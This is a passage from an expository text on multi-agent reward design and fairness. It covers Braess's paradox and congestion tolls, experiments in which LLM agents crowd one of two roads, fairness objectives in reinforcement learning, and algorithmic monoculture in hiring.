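Both tests involved agreement between neighbours, which is easier to reward locally than a 70:30 split. An observer who sees 70 robots at A and 30 at B, and assumes a fixed reward for each site, can infer only that the two rewards are equal, which would explain a 50:50 split equally well. To recover the target, the observer has to allow for rewards that depend on the share of robots at each site, and watch how the robots respond when the split is wrong.

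Šošić and colleagues leave open the question of when local information is enough to reproduce a global behaviour. They give an exact condition for a reward to make a given local policy optimal, but a reward of zero everywhere always meets it because it makes every policy optimal. Their policies are also deterministic, so a swarm that starts from one depot cannot split 70:30 under any reward unless the robots can observe something that distinguishes them.

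## Congestion: drivers, tolls and AI agents on two roads

In a large swarm, rewarding each robot for its marginal effect on the group's score makes the best distribution an equilibrium. Road tolls apply the same principle to drivers, who already have their own objective of arriving quickly. The standard example is a network Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which adding a road makes every trip slower.

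Drivers travel from a depot to a city by an upper or a lower route. Each route has a narrow link, where the travel time equals the share of all drivers using it, and a wide link, which always takes 1. The narrow link comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. If half the drivers take each route, every trip takes ½ + 1 = 1.5.

Now a planner opens a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow links and avoid the wide ones. While the other drivers are evenly split, a trip by the shortcut takes ½ + ½ = 1. The shortcut is never slower than the old routes, because a narrow link takes at most 1 even with every driver on it. So all the drivers switch, both narrow links fill up, and every trip takes 2. No driver can save time by switching back, since an old route now takes 2 as well.

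If a share *c* of the drivers takes the shortcut and the rest split evenly, the average trip takes 1.5 + *c*²/2. A few drivers on the shortcut add little to that average, but the shortcut stays faster than the old routes until everyone takes it.

*D3C* (2020) gives a real example of the effect, in which the mayor of New York closed Broadway near Times Square in 2009 to relieve congestion. In simulations of a similar network, drivers that each learned to shorten their own trips ended up in the bad equilibrium, with trips 1.23 times as long as the best possible. Agents that could learn to compromise came close to the best.

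The price of anarchy in Braess's network is 2/1.5, or 4/3. For travel times, 1 is the best possible ratio and larger ones are worse. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) notes that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic.

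A toll removes the problem. Suppose drivers pay a toll of 0.5, measured in units of time, on each narrow link. When the drivers are evenly split between the old routes, travel time plus tolls totals 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 on an old route and 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 on the shortcut, so nobody gains by switching. The even split is the only equilibrium. Drivers take the shortcut only if neither narrow link carries more than half of them. But anyone on the shortcut uses both narrow links, so the two links' shares would add up to more than 1 and at least one would exceed ½.

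The right toll is 0.5 because that is the delay a driver causes. An extra driver on a narrow link slows everyone already there, so the total delay they add is proportional to the share of drivers on that link, which is ½ at the best split. Economists call this a marginal-cost toll. Individual charges are therefore enough to guarantee the group outcome here, although drivers' time and tolls still add up to 2. Drivers are better off only if the planner returns the revenue to them.

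Real tolls also lead people to drive less. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan cite reviews in which the benefits of road pricing exceed its costs, mainly for this reason and to a smaller extent because drivers spread out better.

### Tolls when every driver matters

When traffic is modelled as a continuous flow, marginal-cost tolls make every equilibrium optimal. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues showed in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) that with a finite number of drivers, these tolls can lead to worse outcomes than no tolls.

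Suppose drivers A and B each live beside a different road to the city. Either road takes one hour if one driver uses it, and two hours for each driver if both do. Getting to the other driver's road takes an extra 1.8 hours. Without tolls, each driver takes the nearby road, because it never takes more than 2 hours and the other road takes at least 2.8.

Under marginal-cost tolls, drivers who share a road each pay a toll worth one hour, because each delays the other by an hour. Both drivers taking their nearby roads is still an equilibrium, but so is each driver making the detour to the other's road and spending 2.8 hours on the trip. If A switched back to the nearby road, A would share it with B, and the two hours of driving plus the toll would be equivalent to three hours. With a detour of just under two hours, trips can take almost three times as long as necessary.

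Marginal-cost tolls allow such bad equilibria because they work like difference rewards. A driver's travel time plus toll equals the amount that driver adds to everyone's total travel time.

Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy for several kinds of toll. A local toll depends only on how a road's own travel time responds to traffic, so the planner does not need to know the rest of the network or where anyone is going. The price of anarchy, shown below, is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, in the least favourable network. The columns show how steeply travel time can rise with traffic.

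| Toll | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
| Earlier tolls using information about the whole network | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Best local toll | 2.012 | 5.101 | 15.551 |
| Best local toll that does not vary with traffic | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Marginal-cost toll | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |

The best local tolls do nearly as well as tolls that use far more information, but even with linear travel times they can leave total travel time at twice the minimum. If each driver uses a single road, and the roads are identical but each driver can reach only some of them, local tolls do not improve the worst case, which stays at 2.012 times the minimum.

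These worst cases have little bearing on a city with thousands of drivers. Paccagnan and colleagues cite an earlier result that marginal-cost tolls become optimal on a fixed network as the number of drivers grows. The ratio of 3 matters more to a designer with a dozen delivery trucks.

### One sentence that fills a road

On two parallel roads with no shortcut, drivers who each want a quick trip have good reason to spread out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether AI agents would do so by having 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads on each of 60 simulated days.

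A road with *n* of the *N* drivers on it takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. If *p* is the share on the first road, the average trip takes

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

minutes, which is 60 for an even split and 100 if everyone takes the same road.

Each agent received the rules, its own routes and travel times for the past five days, and that day's traffic broadcast. The prompt also asked it to consider how the other drivers might react. The agents could not communicate. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of each:

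| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 |
| The tip and a warning | 4% | 95 |

The one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Adding it to the tip lengthened the average trip by 27 to 32 minutes in every pair of runs.

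The first and last broadcasts led to equally long trips for opposite reasons. Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents moved each morning to the road that had been faster, so the whole crowd swung back and forth. With the warning, nearly all of them avoided the emptier road and kept crowding onto the other one. If *f* is the share choosing the road that was emptier the day before, the average trip takes

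60 + 160[(mean of *f* − ½)² + variance of *f*].

Means of 0.96 and 0.04 are equally far from ½, and each adds about 34 minutes.

With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If one of the 47 switched, the other road would carry four agents and take 26.4 minutes, saving that agent about 69 minutes. Yet only about 7% of agents changed roads on a typical day, and the few that reached the emptier road nearly always went back the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them.

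Replacing the warning on day 31 with the previous day's travel times broke the pattern, but at first between 86% and 98% of the agents changed roads at once, which moved the jam to the other road. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes from day 36 to day 50. Keeping the warning and adding the travel times helped less, leaving the average at 86 minutes.

The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash less willing to take the emptier road, but it lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. Both were already avoiding that road when given only the tip. The warning made them avoid it more, but it also made their choices steadier from day to day. For Claude, the first effect added 12.5 minutes and the second saved 9.8.

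Reasoning before answering helped one model and hurt another. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes when it reasoned first and 91.5 when it did not. With the tip alone and its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, filled one road and averaged 92 minutes. It did not fill one road when Ezaki and colleagues turned reasoning off.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes over 40 days, the same as if they had chosen roads by coin toss. The other six saw the tip and warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

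People differed from one another much more than the agents did. Under the warning, some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it. On average, people took it 51% of the time. Of 100 agents, 98 took it on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 11 of 120 people. The variety among people may have kept the human groups balanced, though the experiment does not isolate its effect.

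Another 240 people then shared the roads with AI agents, again in groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The table shows average trip times in minutes.

| AI agents in the group | People | AI agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, they chose it 91% of the time. If all 15 agents take the same road, the group's average trip is shortest when the five people take the other one. The agents' trips then last 80 minutes, the people's 40, and the average is 70, so the groups came within a minute of the best average possible given the agents' choices. People did this without knowing how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that agents made up between 63% and 69% of the group, whether the true share was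 25%, 50% or 75%.

The group averages 71 minutes, but there is a large gap between people and agents. If the agents were driving for clients, those clients would be the ones worse off. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) studies gaps between drivers who enter Braess's network at different points. The next section discusses how to judge such gaps.

### An equilibrium that the agents never reach

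Under the agents' individual objective, no driver gains by leaving an even split. With 25 drivers on each road, every trip takes 60 minutes, and a driver who switched would take 61.6. In any Nash equilibrium of a single day, the expected numbers on the two roads differ by at most one driver, because otherwise someone on the busier road would gain by moving. In the worst equilibrium, all 50 drivers choose by coin toss, and the average trip takes 60.8 minutes.

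The two examples fail in different ways. In Braess's network, drivers successfully pursue their objective and reach a bad equilibrium, so the planner has to change the objective with a toll. On the two roads, the objective has the right equilibrium, but similar agents that react alike to the same message do not reach it, so a designer who checked only the equilibria would miss the problem.

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each agent responds to what the others actually do. Under the warning, GPT agents seem to have responded to a prediction about the others that was wrong every day. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but they fit the pattern. If one agent makes this mistake it costs the group little, but 50 copies making it together fill a road. (A later section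 covers traders who make the same mistakes about prices.)

Fifty identical agents would still do well if their shared policy were close to a coin toss. Given only the tip, GPT-5.4 mini came fairly close to this, with 54% choosing the emptier road and an average trip of 64 minutes.

Language models have trouble differing from their copies in simpler tasks too. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs of players for giving different answers to open prompts, such as to name a city. Across 16 models, copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for pairs of people. The models often described the right strategy of picking something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. When the reward was for matching, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%.

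### Other experiments with bars and roads

Earlier experiments on how well language models share a limited resource have conflicting results, partly because their set-ups differ. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) repeated a 2009 human experiment with 18 GPT-4o agents in place of the people. The agents played 40 rounds with two routes and, in separate runs, 40 rounds on a version of Braess's network. The study varied how the prompt described earlier rounds. The prompt gave either a full transcript or a summary, included either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more the best route would have earned.

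With full transcripts, only about 15% of the agents were on the emptier route in an average round. Summaries raised this share to about 40%, close to an even split. Transcripts seemed to make agents react only to the latest round and so switch routes together.

In the Braess version, the same changes led agents into the bad equilibrium. When agents saw full transcripts with payoffs and everyone's choices, about 5 of the 18 took the shortcut on average. When they saw summaries of their own choices and regret, 17.7 did, compared with 14.8 in the human experiment. If all 18 agents take the shortcut, each loses 360 points per trip, but if they split evenly between the two routes and none takes the shortcut, each loses 300. Summaries brought agents closer to equilibrium in both games, which raised their earnings on two routes, where the equilibrium is good, and generally lowered them in Braess's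 network, where it is bad.

Goodyear and colleagues also found that agents were steadier when they saw only their own history. Ezaki and colleagues found the opposite, with agents that saw only their own history switching roads almost in unison. Goodyear's agents reasoned step by step and saw every earlier round, while Ezaki's saw five days of history and did not reason before choosing. Neither study shows which difference matters.

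Results from the bar problem are just as mixed. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a simulated space with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. In all ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above that limit. Their task was easier than that of drivers, who all commit to a road at once, because the agents could talk to their neighbours, leave at any time and, if they were inside, know immediately when the bar was crowded. At each step, 76.5% of the agents inside stayed when the bar was comfortable, compared with 42.4% when it was not. The prompt gave them no goal, and many stayed in the crowd and wrote cheerful messages about it.

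In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents decide simultaneously in each round, without communicating, whether to request one of two units of a resource. Larger models requested more than two units in total in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin toss, this would have happened in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson describe this as more capable agents doing worse, but they acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts assigned. Personality can make a large difference. When three agents competed for one unit, they overloaded the system in 25% of rounds if all were risk-averse and in 89% if all were optimists. A group that rarely overloads the system can still fail in another way. In the most cautious group, agents' longest stretches without the resource averaged 73.5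 rounds.

Other evidence does not support a simple link between capability and failure. In the one-round games that Sinishaw and colleagues studied, frontier models were better than several open-weight models at choosing different actions. Reasoning shortened trips for GPT-5.4 mini but lengthened them for GPT-6 Luna. Designers therefore have to test a population of the model they intend to use, with the same settings and messages.

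### Learners that beat the equilibrium

Simpler learning agents can do better than the equilibrium in Braess's network by never settling into it. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 agents over 100,000 rounds. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how good each action is. After each trip, each agent in the simulation moved its estimate for the route it had taken partway towards the new travel time. It then chose the route with the best estimate 99% of the time and a random route the other 1%.

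The average travel time repeatedly dropped suddenly towards 1.5 and then slowly rose again, instead of staying at 2. The cycles come from outdated estimates. An agent learns nothing about a route it isn't using, so it can keep avoiding the shortcut after it has become fast again. When agents updated their estimates for the other routes as quickly as for the one they were using, the cycles disappeared and the agents went to the bad equilibrium.

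The group did best when every agent learned fast, moving its estimate about 60% to 80% of the way toward the latest result after each trip. But if all the others use a rate of 60%, the designer of a single agent can shorten its trips by choosing about 1%. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax found no shared learning rate that a designer would want to keep, and the choices designers would settle on improve little on the bad equilibrium. Someone who programs the whole fleet can therefore get the benefit of the cycles, but it is unlikely to last among competing companies.

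The same information can also have opposite effects on different learners. Ezaki and colleagues ran their two-road game with simple agents that favoured whichever road they estimated to be faster. The busier road carried 56% of these agents on average when they received no travel reports. Broadcasting the previous day's travel times raised this to 94%, because the agents all responded to the same numbers. The same reports had made GPT agents spread out more.

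### Breaking up the crowd

One remedy is to send agents different messages. Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to some agents in groups of 20 and yesterday's travel times to the rest. Trips averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Agents that see the travel times choose the previously emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents choose it about 4% of the time, so warning 30% of the group splits it about evenly between the roads. But this mixture suits one model, and the designer would have to find a new mixture whenever an update changed how agents respond.

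Private advice is less sensitive to such details. Each morning, a dispatcher could tell 25 of the 50 drivers, picked at random, to take the north road and the others to take the south road. If everyone else complies, a driver who follows the advice takes 60 minutes and one who ignores it takes 61.6. The advice is a correlated equilibrium, like the shared coin on the radio channel, and over time each driver is assigned to each road about equally often.

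Private advice can also help when drivers do not know the state of the roads. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) studies a planner who knows the state and recommends a route to each driver. Telling every driver everything is known to be inefficient in such cases. On two parallel roads where travel times rise linearly with traffic, private recommendations that drivers have reason to follow can achieve the best result under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when drivers are more uncertain. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) also treats the planner's task as choosing a set of private messages whose equilibrium has the lowest total cost.

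Braess's network is harder, because the shortcut is at least as fast as the other routes whatever other drivers do. Drivers therefore have no reason to follow advice to avoid it, just as players in the prisoner's dilemma have no reason to cooperate when a coin toss tells them to. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan note that in congestion games with a continuous flow of drivers, correlated equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria. They avoided this limit by exploiting the imperfections of Q-learners. Their recommender knew each agent's current estimates and chose signals that would lead that agent to the desired route. This steered even large groups close to the best outcome. They suspect that the method would fail with learners that eventually stop making avoidable mistakes.

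On the two roads, a designer could also let a random number generator make the final choice. Fifty fair coins would give an average trip of 60.8 minutes, which is shorter than with any of the four broadcasts. Owners would have no reason to override the coins, since everyone tossing one is an equilibrium. (In Braess's network they would. If all the other drivers toss coins to choose between the old routes, a driver can cut the trip from 1.5 to 1 by taking the shortcut.)

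Making the language model's own output more random is less reliable. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, reduced agreement between copies, but people were still better at giving different answers, even when the temperature was extreme. Higher temperatures also made copies worse at matching when that was the goal. For GPT-5.4 mini on the two roads, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 barely changed the effect of the warning. Copies got better at giving different answers when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many valid answers and then pick one at random.

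Mixing different models may help, but only if they err in different directions. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies of the same model. On the two roads, however, all three model families avoided the emptier road after the warning, choosing it 4%, 13% and 13% of the time. If a group with equal numbers of each chose at the same rates, only 10% of its agents would take that road, and the average trip would still take at least 85 minutes.

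Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that diversity can do harm. Seven agents, most of them running different small language models, competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The diverse groups overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group in the comparison when it could serve fewer than half of the agents. When it could serve more than half, diverse groups that also learned from their rewards did best.

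The results for the simplest group come from a calculation in which each agent independently decides at random whether to request the resource, with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. When the resource was scarce, the group that did worst consisted of identical agents that learned. Johnson's results therefore support random requests at a well-chosen rate more than they support using copies of one model.

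Tolls would probably help the AI agents on the two roads less than they would help the drivers in Braess's network. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a marginal-cost toll would double the gain from switching, from 69 minutes to the equivalent of 138. But the agents were already passing up that 69-minute gain every day because they expected the other road to fill. Announcing a toll on the crowded road in advance might even strengthen that expectation, by giving every agent another reason to think the others were about to switch.

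## Fair treatment of many users

In the mixed groups on two roads, trips averaged 71 minutes overall, but about 44 minutes for people and 80 minutes for AI agents. An average does not show such gaps, and neither does any objective that adds up what each person gets. The problem arises even when one system serves only two users.

Suppose an assistant can help either Ana or Ben at each step, and whoever gets help gains 1. The designer wants both to get help equally often. The simplest reward gives weight *w* to Ana's gains and 1 − *w* to Ben's. If the assistant helps Ana on a share *x* of the steps, its average reward is

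*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*).

This is a straight line in *x*, as with the half-and-half outcome on the two roads, so no weights make the equal split better than every other split. If one user has a larger weight, the assistant does best by always helping that user. With equal weights, never helping Ben scores as well as helping both users equally.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a goal built from several rewards, then some fixed weighting of those rewards also gives that order. A single Markov reward, however it is designed, therefore cannot rank policies by how well the worst-off user does, by how many users reach a minimum, or by one user's total once another has enough. It also cannot give one user strict priority over another. The exceptions are trivial, such as when the same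 user is worst off under every policy.

Suppose we rank policies by how well the worst-off user does. Always helping Ana and always helping Ben tie, because each leaves one user with 0. Splitting help equally ranks higher, because each user gets ½. A weighted sum of the users' outcomes can't produce this ranking, because if it gives the first two policies the same score, it gives every split between them that score too.

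Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is a stricter test than Abel and colleagues used. They argue that learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. The equal split fails the weaker test too, because an assistant without memory can achieve it only by choosing at random.

The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group ranks gambles by expected utility, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Someone concerned for the worst-off user is indifferent between always helping Ana and always helping Ben, but prefers tossing a coin to choose between them. This preference violates the first condition, because expected utility cannot rank a coin toss above both of its possible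 results.

### Scoring the users' totals

The designer can instead apply a fairness function, such as the minimum or the product, to the two users' expected totals. In the example, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = ½.

Standard reinforcement learning cannot optimise such a function directly. It works backwards from the last step, choosing the action that yields the most reward from there on. This is valid only if the value of later steps adds to that of earlier ones. With a product, the value of another unit for Ben depends on how much Ana gets over the whole task.

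Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem with occupancy measures, which give the probability of each state and action at each step. Each user's expected total is linear in these probabilities, and linear constraints ensure that some policy could produce them. Because the fairness function is concave, the task is a convex optimisation problem, solvable in polynomial time. To recover the policy, the designer divides the probability of each state and action by the total probability of that state. In the assistant's case, the resulting policy is a coin toss at every step.

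Ju and colleagues use a family of fairness functions with an adjustable parameter α. If user *i*'s expected total is *V*ᵢ, the score is

Σ *V*ᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

with log *V*ᵢ replacing each term when α is 1. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum. At α = 1 it ranks policies by the product of the totals, and as α grows it comes to depend only on the worst-off user.

These choices agree when the users gain equally from help. Suppose instead that Ben gains 2 from each step of help and Ana still gains 1. The table gives the best policy under each score and the average gain per step.

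| Score | Share of steps for Ana | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Product (α = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| α = 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| Worst-off user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Maximizing the product of the two users' gains gives them equal time, while maximizing the worst-off user's gain gives them equal gains, so most of the time goes to the user who is harder to help. The product has a practical advantage if the designer doubts that the two users' gains are on the same scale. Doubling all of Ben's figures doubles the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Under the worst-off score, the same change would move time from Ben to Ana.

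Ju and colleagues also give a method for environments that the designer does not know in advance. Its total shortfall from the best fair policy grows with the square root of the number of learning rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds only if every user receives at least a small positive reward at every step, because otherwise the logarithm could be infinitely negative.

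### Remembering who has had less

A fairness function of expected totals can give a high score to policies that treat people very unequally in practice. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin once, on its first day, and helps only the winner from then on. Ana and Ben have the same expected totals as they would if it tossed a coin at every step, so the score is the same, although one of them never gets any help. Even with a toss at every step, the difference between the numbers of times Ana and Ben get help has a standard deviation of 10 over 100 steps.

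An assistant that remembers past steps can help whoever has received less help so far. The difference then never exceeds one step, and the assistant doesn't need to choose at random. Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with a similar choice between two rewards, in which the best action can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected.

The designer can turn this rule into an ordinary reward by including the running difference in the state and giving the assistant a reward of 1 for helping the user who is behind. The kind of fairness this produces depends on what the assistant records. If Ben gains twice as much as Ana from each step, an assistant that counts steps splits its time equally, which is also the split that maximizes the product of their gains. An assistant that counts gains helps Ana on two-thirds of the steps, which is also the split that maximizes the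 gain of the worse-off user.

An agent that has to learn what to do in every situation needs a lot of memory. If an assistant serves 20 users and records only which of five levels each user is at, there are about 95 trillion possible combinations. A fixed rule such as "help whoever is furthest behind" avoids this problem, but it may work badly when the assistant's choice now affects whom it can help later.

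### Fairness among agents that choose for themselves

So far one controller has served everyone. When each agent chooses its own policy, the designer can still make fairness part of the agents' objectives. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) defines games in which each agent's utility can be any continuous function that is concave in its own occupancy measure. The utility can then depend on the balance of the agent's long-run behaviour as well as its total reward. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues prove that such a game always has an equilibrium in which each agent uses a single, possibly randomised, policy.

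In one experiment by Gemp and colleagues, two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert every day. A player gets 3 if both attend that player's favourite, 2 if both attend the other concert, and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtracted a penalty from both players' utilities, equal to the squared difference between how often both attend Bach and how often both attend Stravinsky. In all ten trials the players ended up near the same equilibrium, in which each chose their favourite 60% of the time, whatever had happened the day before.

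The result is fair by the chosen measure but poor for both players. They attend Bach together on 24% of days and Stravinsky together on another 24%, and they miss each other on the remaining 52%. Each averages 1.2, which is less than the 2 a player would get if both always attended the concert that player likes less. Taking turns would be just as fair and would give each of them 2.5. Their policies could have done this, because both players saw the previous day's choices. The penalty compares only evenings together at Bach with evenings together at Stravinsky, so players who never met would also avoid it.

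In these games an agent's utility cannot depend directly on the other agents' occupancy measures. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) remove this restriction in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*. A designer could then, for example, reward two service robots for spreading their combined visits evenly over the users, even if one robot visits only Ana and the other only Ben. Barakat and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists, and that if no agent can gain by a small change to its policy, no agent can gain by a large one.

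Their proof requires each utility to be jointly concave in all the agents' occupancy measures, which excludes the product of two agents' frequencies. A designer who wants that product could instead use the sum of the two frequencies' logarithms, which is jointly concave and ranks pairs of positive frequencies the same way.

A designer who has no formula for fairness might ask a language model to judge it. *FairMarket-RL* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) used a model to score each round of a simulated market with two sellers and one buyer, and added the scores to the traders' rewards. Average fairness scores rose to almost 0.9, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 without the added rewards. The traders had trained on those scores, so the more informative result is that the sellers fully met demand in 92% of rounds. Without the scores, they met about 70% of demand, and one seller earned about 35%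 more than the other.

### Three employers and the same applicants

Suppose many systems make decisions about the same people. For example, three employers screen the same qualified applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of them. The number of applicants rejected by all three depends on how much their errors overlap.

| Where the errors fall | Each employer's error rate | Share that all three reject | Ratio to independent errors |
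|---|---|---|---|
| Always on different people | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Independently | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Always on the same people | 10% | 10% | 100 |

Among 10,000 qualified applicants, about 10 are rejected by every employer if the employers' errors are independent, and 1,000 are if the errors are identical. Any score based on an employer's own error rate is the same in all three rows, so testing employers one at a time will not reveal the difference.

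Knowing which applicants were rejected does not help a designer who scores each employer separately and adds up the scores. Suppose two employers must each reject one of two equally good applicants, and the designer wants them to reject different people. This is the same problem as using each of two roads once, with applicants in place of roads, so no such sum can express it. The designer needs to score both employers' decisions about the same person together.

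In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose the ratio in the last column as such a score. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the product of the systems' separate failure rates. They used it to test whether systems that share parts tend to fail the same people. In one set of experiments, they trained classifiers for related tasks, such as predicting from census data whether someone has a job, a certain income or health insurance. They trained some sets of classifiers on the same people's records and others on separate samples of the same population. The error rates were almost identical, but classifiers trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people.

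In the census experiment, comparing racial groups would have missed most of this effect, because the ratio for groups stayed near 1 while the ratio for individuals was consistently higher. Shared errors are hard to monitor at the individual level because privacy rules may stop anyone from linking the decisions that different organisations make about the same person.

Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In tasks with photographs of faces, classifiers trained from scratch on the same small dataset shared more failures than those built on a shared model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the small dataset. Adapting the shared model without changing any of its internal settings produced more shared failures than retraining those settings.

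Recent evidence from hiring agrees with the experiments on shared data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined employers that bought screening from the same vendor and found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. In the largest earlier study of first-round screening in the United States, rejections had matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison does not show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes, since some applicants may be unsuitable for every job.

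Buying models from different vendors may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' outputs are strongly correlated even when wrong. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across hiring systems.

### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

A system of fair parts can be unfair even without errors. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts from a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If *D* measures how much two people differ in relevant ways, on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of success may differ by at most *D*.

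Suppose two students differ by 0.1, and every college admits the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.2. Each college is exactly at the limit. But students care most about getting into at least one college, and with two independent applications their chances are 0.51 and 0.36, a difference of 0.15. With three colleges the difference is 0.17. It eventually falls, to 0.08 with ten colleges, because both students become almost certain to get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento prove that colleges that are each fair can together break the limit in this way for any nontrivial measure of difference. They also find that if the existing colleges together are fair and give everyone at least an even chance, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair.

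Systems that are each fair can still produce unequal outcomes when they compete. Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement. A job advertiser bids for Ana and Ben with probability 0.5 each, because they are equally qualified. A seller of household goods bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana buys more, and the seller wins whenever both advertisers bid. Ana then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though the job advertiser treated them identically.

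Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for settling such contests guarantees a fair outcome for every combination of fair advertisers. Their repair is to choose one advertiser at random before anyone bids and let only that advertiser decide, which leaves the advertisers' own rules unchanged. If each advertiser is chosen half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. But the space is empty more often, since Ana's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.9 to 0.65 and Ben's from 0.6 to 0.35.

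### When every firm uses the better algorithm

Shared decisions can hurt the firms too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. They prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm of this kind that is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used their own recruiters.

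For example, suppose one of three candidates is strong and the other two are equally weak. A recruiter ranks the strong candidate first, second or third with probabilities ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. The algorithm's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
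|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

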